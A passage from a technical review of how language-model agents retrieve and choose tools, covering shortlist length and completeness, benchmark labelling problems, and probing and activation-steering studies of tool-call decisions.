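| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Chosen by the program, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Longer lists made Claude's choice harder, but they included the correct tool often enough to make up for it. The last two rows differ by only two of the 120 requests, so the main advantage of the adaptive lists is that they save tokens.

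The difference between 93.1% and 87.1% also overstates the harm from extra tools, because the two figures cover different requests. The shorter, adaptive lists contain the correct tool mostly when the request is easy. On the 23 requests where BM25 ranked the correct tool second to fifth, Claude chose correctly 60.9% of the time with five tools and 48% of the time with the adaptive lists. Those lists included the correct tool 62.3% of the time, and Claude picked it in 76.8% of those cases.

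Other systems cut the list at a natural break in the ranking. *MagicSelector* (2026), from the phone maker HONOR, sets the cutoff using sharp drops in the relevance score and shifts in meaning between neighbouring tools. Near-duplicates have similar scores and meanings, so this method would tend to keep them together and leave the choice among them to the model.

### Tasks that need every tool

So far, a shortlist has counted as a success if it contains one relevant tool, but many tasks need several. In the 58-tool example, a random list of 20 contains at least one of the four relevant tools 83% of the time, but all four only 1.1% of the time. A good search does much better, but real results also show a gap between finding one relevant tool and finding all of them.

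*Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) measures completeness, the share of requests for which the shortlist contains every required tool. On ToolRet, with the search for each request limited to tools from its own source dataset, five methods had a completeness of 58% to 67% on requests that need one tool and 8% to 17% on requests that need four or more. More than half of ToolRet's requests need only one tool, so an overall score obscures this drop. It can also favour a retriever that is worse for multi-tool requests, since the best method for single-tool requests fell behind two others on requests that need two or three tools.

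The gap was even wider on 345 requests from AppWorld, which typically need six of its 456 APIs. An embedding search limited to 16 tools found 19% of the required tools on average and the complete set for 2% of requests. Having a language model split each request into parts raised recall to 42%, but completeness only to 3.5%. The missing tools were often prerequisites that the request didn't mention, such as a login tool.

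COLT and AnyTool did much better. COLT, which was trained on 90 labelled requests to learn which tools go together, reached 33% completeness. AnyTool, in which language models browse the catalogue app by app, reached 30% without training but typically took 31 model calls and about five minutes per request. It usually found the tool that the request named but stopped before collecting the tools that supply that tool's inputs. COLT ranked most of the tools it missed between 17th and 50th, so a longer shortlist would have included them.

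Zhang then let an agent attempt 60 of these tasks with COLT's shortlists. The agent completed all 21 tasks whose shortlist included every required tool and 2 of the other 39. Those 21 tasks may have been easier, so Zhang ran all 60 again with exactly the required tools. The agent now completed 26 of the 39, so better shortlists could have helped it complete as many as 24 more tasks. It completed 20 of the 21, so the irrelevant tools on COLT's shortlists had done no visible harm.

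These results are the clearest evidence that better retrieval can lead to more completed tasks. However, they come from one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which, unlike the agents in MM-ToolSandBox, couldn't search again when it noticed that a tool was missing. AppWorld also has very few interchangeable APIs, so the experiment shows the value of finding an irreplaceable tool but provides little evidence about how to choose among tools that do the same job.

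### The problem with a single correct answer

A benchmark that labels only one tool as correct can't reward a search for finding a better one. Suppose the labelled tool works 70% of the time and an unlabelled equivalent works 95% of the time. A search that always returns the labelled tool has perfect recall, while one that always returns the unlabelled tool has zero recall, even though its user completes 25 more tasks out of every 100.

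According to *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, researchers usually pick tools first, write requests to fit them, and label those tools as the correct answers, as ToolBench's researchers did. The labels therefore reflect relevance, and because nobody checks whether another tool would have done the job better, they aren't evidence that the labelled tool is the best choice.

Shi and colleagues defend ToolRet's labels by arguing that similar tools often differ in important details, and that a retriever should be able to find the most suitable one. For a request to find news articles in Chinese, for example, a search tool with a language setting is better than one without. This defence is fair when the tools differ in what they can do, but it doesn't help when two tools offer the same functions and one fails more often, because the labels don't reflect failure rates.

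The second situation seems common. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* split ToolRet's requests into single steps and found at least one equivalent tool for 68% of the steps, and a complete alternative set of tools for 75% of the requests. A language model judged these equivalents from their documentation without running them, so some may not work.

Training appears to help less when the equivalents are accepted as correct. With one correct answer per request, Tool-Embed-4B scored 7.2 points higher than Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the general-purpose model it was trained from. With equivalents accepted, its lead shrank to 3.8 points, and on code functions it fell slightly behind. Almost half of the apparent gain may therefore have come from learning to prefer the labelled provider over others that would also work.

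That estimate may be too high. The researchers looked for equivalents only among the top 20 results from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which could favour that model and related models. On app functions, the three Qwen3 models gained about 9 to 10 points from the new labels, compared with 4 to 7 for the other general-purpose methods.

Counting only one function as correct for each request may also have affected the test of shortlist length. The test's 370 functions include near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`. A longer shortlist is more likely to include a near-duplicate of the correct function, so some of the extra mistakes Claude made with five tools may have been good choices.

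A more drastic check is to remove the labelled tools and see whether the agent still succeeds. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with maths problems, leaving only five other tools from the same branch of maths. Recall would be zero, yet GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell only from 57.9% to 49.8%, and Claude 4.6's from 98.4% to 97.8%. Claude called a tool on only 15% of the problems and mostly did the maths itself, so the result doesn't show that the other tools were good substitutes. But it does show that b can be nearly as high as a when the model can manage without tools, in which case better retrieval can add almost nothing.

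To find out whether the tool that most closely matches a request is also the best of several that do the same job, researchers would have to run every candidate on the same requests and score the results. Chu and colleagues came closer to this than any of the benchmarks above by recording answers from competing web search providers, but they covered only three providers of one service.

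## What a model's internal activity shows about its choice of tool

The evidence so far comes from which tools agents called and which tasks they completed. Two agents can call the same tool for different reasons, so some researchers have examined the model's internal computation that leads to the call.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the last layer's hidden state determines the next token. Researchers can train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict something such as which tool a request needs. If the probe predicts well on new prompts, the hidden state contains that information in an easily readable form, although the model may not use it.

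In an activation intervention, researchers change the hidden state while the model is running and see whether the output changes. They may add a chosen list of numbers (steering) or copy in part of the hidden state from another prompt (activation patching).

If an agent chooses tools by relevance, the model's hidden state just before a call should contain a signal for which tool fits the request. That signal should depend on the wording of the request and the tool definitions, but not on a tool's failure rate or price. If the agent chooses by expected utility, the signal should also differ between tools that fit equally well. It should be stronger for a tool that succeeds more often, weaker for one that costs more, and should change with the value of a success. Under both accounts, changing the signal should change the choice.

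The expected-utility prediction applies only if the agent actually estimates outcomes. Someone who claims only that agents behave as if they maximized expected utility predicts nothing about hidden states. Evidence from inside the model is therefore mostly relevant to the descriptive question of what agents do.

### Reading and switching the chosen tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, took two or three requests that should lead to each tool and recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt. The average of these states is the tool's vector, v. For a new request with hidden state h, their method predicts:

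the tool t with the highest cos(h, vₜ)

The researchers' method of reading the hidden state has the same form as a vector search over tool definitions, but it doesn't show that the model itself compares cosines.

To steer a model from tool a to tool b, they added part of the difference between the two vectors, once, before the model wrote the tool's name:

h ← h + 0.7 × (v_b − v_a)

The main test used eight Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and a list of 15 everyday tools. Steering made the models name the target tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% without steering. When Gemma 3 4B was asked about the weather in Tokyo and steered towards the search tool, it searched for "weather in Tokyo".

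Steering at the last layer may only raise the score of the first word in the target tool's name. Four of the tools had names beginning with "get", and none of the eight models could be steered from one of these to another. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore built a second direction that only raises the name's score, and compared it with the tool vectors on three models. At the last layer, the second direction worked at least as well. In the middle layers, the tool vectors switched more calls, and they kept 92% to 100% of their effect without the part that raised the name's score. The models therefore seem to make part of the choice before settling on a word to write.

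It is less clear what the vectors represent. The researchers also tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, four base models from the Gemma and Llama families named the right tool in only 2% to 10% of cases, yet it could be identified from their hidden states in 61% to 82%. Those hidden states may simply reflect what the request is about, rather than a choice of tool that the model can't write as a call. A small text encoder given only the request, with no list of tools, identified the right one 81% of the time.

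Training models to follow instructions widened the gap in the other direction. Three instruction-tuned models named the right tool 90% to 95% of the time, but the method found it in their hidden states only 53% to 74% of the time, so the method evidently misses much of what determines which tool they call.

Differences in topic can't explain all the steering results. When every tool on the list concerned airline bookings, steering still switched the chosen tool in 52% of pairs in one model and 44% in another. It worked less well on ToolBench services, where it usually moved the call to the right field, such as finance, but reached the exact service in only 23% to 37% of pairs. None of the sampled attempts to switch between services in the same field succeeded. The names of these services began with the same word, which explains at least part of this failure.

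Similar tools were also harder to separate on MetaTool, a benchmark with ten similar candidates per request. Steering switched the chosen tool in 47% to 57% of calls for the most similar third of tool pairs, compared with 67% to 84% for the least similar third.

The method has a more basic problem with functionally equivalent tools. It builds each tool's vector from requests that should lead to that tool. Equivalent tools share the same requests, so their vectors should be almost identical. The main prompts listed only names and parameters, with no descriptions, success rates or prices. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected a preference for the more reliable of two equivalent tools.

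The model is also more likely to name the wrong tool when a request's hidden state is about equally close to two tool vectors. Across four models, a smaller gap between the top two cosine similarities predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. These figures rest on only 13 to 61 errors per model. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to the tools' full names predicted errors about as well but took longer.

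The gap measures how hard it is to tell which tool the request fits, which is a question about relevance. A small gap doesn't show that the call will probably fail, because a call counted as wrong here if it named a tool other than the labelled one, and nobody ran the tools. Two interchangeable weather services should produce a small gap even if both work perfectly.

### When a model needs a tool

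Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, looked for a signal of whether a model needs a tool at all. They built When2Tool, a set of 18 kinds of task with 2,700 test questions. Each kind has easy, medium and hard versions, and the tasks fall into three groups:

| What the model has to judge | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it can do the calculation | 20 + 20 | Arithmetic with numbers in the trillions |
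| Whether it has the information | The capital of France | A fact about an invented entity |
| Whether it can follow every step | The output of a one-line program | The output of a program that repeats 20 times |

Each model first attempted the tasks without tools, and the tasks it failed were labelled as needing a tool. A linear probe was then trained to predict this label from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On 2,250 new single-step tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

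The models' behaviour was much less selective. With no instruction about how often to use tools, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly also reduced calls on the hard tasks, where accuracy fell more for each call avoided. Asking models to reason in writing first helped some of them, but Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83% to 48% because it described the calls it would make but did not produce valid ones.

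Sun and colleagues then used the probe's prediction to control how the model began its answer, with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Calls fell more on easy tasks (0.66 fewer per task) than on hard ones (0.24 fewer). On separate web search tasks, the method cut calls by up to 56% without reducing accuracy.

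The paper's results support the claim that a probe can predict from a model's hidden state whether the model would fail without tools. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that models already know when they need tools but fail to act on it. The experiment puts the probe's decision into the text as the opening sentence, so it doesn't show what role the hidden-state signal plays when the model decides without that sentence.

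The probe may also be detecting which kinds of task are hard for the model, rather than assessing each task separately. It still performed well within each level of difficulty, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91 on the medium tasks, but each level mixes 15 kinds of task, so the probe could still be relying on the kind of task.

A good probe has to beat simple clues such as the length of the prompt. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe scored 0.881 on the same scale when predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests, but prompt length alone scored 0.657.

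Need is closer to expected utility than the identity of a tool is, because a model that would fail alone has more to gain from a call. When2Tool's tools run locally and reliably, so a model that can use them properly gains most where it would otherwise fail, and need is a good guide to whether to call. The choice between two tools, A and B, depends on which brings the larger gain. Leaving costs aside, the difference is:

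[P(success with A) − P(success alone)] − [P(success with B) − P(success alone)] = P(success with A) − P(success with B)

The chance of succeeding without a tool cancels out when two tools are compared. A hidden state that encodes the need for a tool, however well, therefore gives no basis for choosing between two equivalent tools. Wu, Lee and colleagues also trained probes to predict a tool's utility, but these were unreliable, which suggests that a tool's likely benefit is much harder to read from hidden states than the need for it.

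### A default towards calling a tool

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how a model decides whether to call a tool. They wrote pairs of long coding prompts that differed in a single verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept 500 pairs in which the verb had this effect, so selection partly explains the clean contrast within the pairs.

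Every tool call by this model begins with a special marker, so the first token of its answer shows whether it has chosen to call a tool. Patching the hidden state at layer 24 from a "write" prompt into its "discuss" partner produced a tool call every time. Averaging the differences in hidden state between the two kinds of prompt over 300 pairs gave a single vector. Adding this vector made the model call a tool on all the held-out "discuss" prompts, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" prompts.

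The same vector also worked outside coding prompts, though less completely in realistic conversations. In customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 available tools, adding it produced a call on 70% of turns where the model would otherwise have answered in text, and subtracting it stopped 37% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

The most surprising result concerns where the tendency to call comes from. An agent's prompt usually contains instructions about its role, definitions of the tools, and a template that shows how to format a call. Gong and colleagues removed these parts in turn and measured the probability that Qwen3-8B would start a call:

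| Prompt contains | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool definitions and template | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role and template | 95% | 41% |
| Role and tool definitions | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Template only | Almost 100% | 99.5% |

When given only the template, the model almost always started a call even though the prompt defined no tool. Neither account explains this well, since there is no description to match and no particular tool whose result the model could predict. The template seems to make the model start a call by default when the user has given it a task, since empty messages and unrelated questions led to no calls.

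Verbs such as "discuss" then suppress the default of calling a tool. Gong and colleagues traced the suppression to features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text. The features that made a call less likely were more active on requests to discuss or analyse. Turning off the five strongest made the model start a call on 25.5% of those requests, up from none. Verbs such as "write" mostly did not suppress the default. The researchers found the same general pattern in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families.

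Another paper called *To Call or Not to Call*, by Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), supports the idea that models lean towards calling a tool by default. In six models, the internal evidence against a call had to outweigh the evidence for it before the model was evenly balanced between calling and not calling. Cancelling this offset reduced unnecessary calls and improved overall accuracy. In the expected-utility formula, the offset would act as a fixed bonus for calling any tool.

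The suppression is compatible with both relevance ranking and expected utility, because a request to discuss code fits a code-writing tool poorly and calling the tool would bring little benefit. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the benefit of a call while keeping the wording of the request fixed. Gong and colleagues did not do this, nor did they study which tool a model selects or whether the call helps.

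### How to look for a signal of expected success

None of these studies gave a model two tools with the same text and different records. Identifying the chosen tool from a model's hidden state can't show whether the model chose by relevance or expected utility either, because the model has to represent the tool before writing its name, whatever the reason for the choice.

Some evidence suggests that a model's hidden states could contain estimates of success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used linear probes to predict, before a model started to answer, how often it would answer questions correctly. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports individual neurons whose activity tracks expected reward, though its evidence that they affect the model's behaviour is preliminary. Both papers concern the model's own work rather than the reliability of an outside tool.

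An experiment could start with pairs of tools with identical descriptions and parameters. Their names would be arbitrary and begin with different words, and the prompt would give them different success rates and prices. The models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a tool's entry can reflect only what came earlier. The request and the value of success should therefore come before the tools. The researchers would shuffle names, positions and records so that none of them predicted another. They would then train a probe on the hidden state at the end of each entry to predict that tool's expected utility.

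The probe could appear to work by picking up only the success rate given in the prompt, so the test also has to vary how much success is worth. Suppose tool X succeeds 95% of the time and costs 2, while tool Y succeeds 80% of the time and costs 0.5. If success is worth 10, both have an expected utility of 7.5. If it is worth 20, X has 17 and Y has 15.5. A signal of expected utility should therefore be equal for the two tools when success is worth 10 and stronger for X when it is worth 20, even though their success rates haven't changed. A signal that tracked only the success rate would be stronger for X in both cases.

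The probe also needs testing on kinds of tool and task that were absent from its training data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) puts all runs of a task in the same split of the data, so a probe can't do well by recognizing a task from its training. It also measures how well the probe separates successes from failures within a single task. A test of tool choice can similarly compare tools for the same request, which rules out a probe that has learned only which requests are easy.

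The researchers would then raise the signal at one tool's entry while leaving the text unchanged. If the model chose that tool more often, whatever its name and position, that would show the signal affects the choice. Raising the signal by the equivalent of ten percentage points of success should lead to about as many extra calls as a real ten-point improvement in the tool's recorded success rate. Random changes of the same size should have little effect, and the result should hold after the researchers remove any part of the change that simply raises the score of the tool's name.

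If changing the signal found by the probe shifted the model's choice as predicted, this would be direct evidence that the model weighs outcomes. If changing it had no effect, the model would probably be processing the record without using that signal to choose.

Failing to find a signal would be harder to interpret. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 for one model using extended reasoning, while a small neural network reached 0.76, so some information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) also found irregular patterns in its steering vectors for tool use, which it attributes to models learning about tools from the prompt and not from training. A model that reasons in writing might compare the tools only in that text, after reading all the entries.

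### Short lists and large catalogues

The tool lists in these experiments are far shorter than a catalogue such as ToolBench's, which has nearly 47,000 tools. Most of Wu, Wang and colleagues' steering tests used 15. When they increased the list to 150 in a less strict test on three models, the share of calls that switched to the exact target fell from 63–75% to 20–25%. In about 90% or more of the failures, the model began with the right first word but finished with a different name. Much of the drop may therefore come from a limit of the steering method rather than from how models choose from long lists.

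Agents with large catalogues usually search first, so the model may still make its final choice from a list of five or ten tools. The experiments are more realistic for that step than the size of the catalogue suggests. But a search for one function can fill the shortlist with near-duplicates, and steering was least effective at separating similar tools. The studies also don't examine a model's hidden states as it writes a search query.
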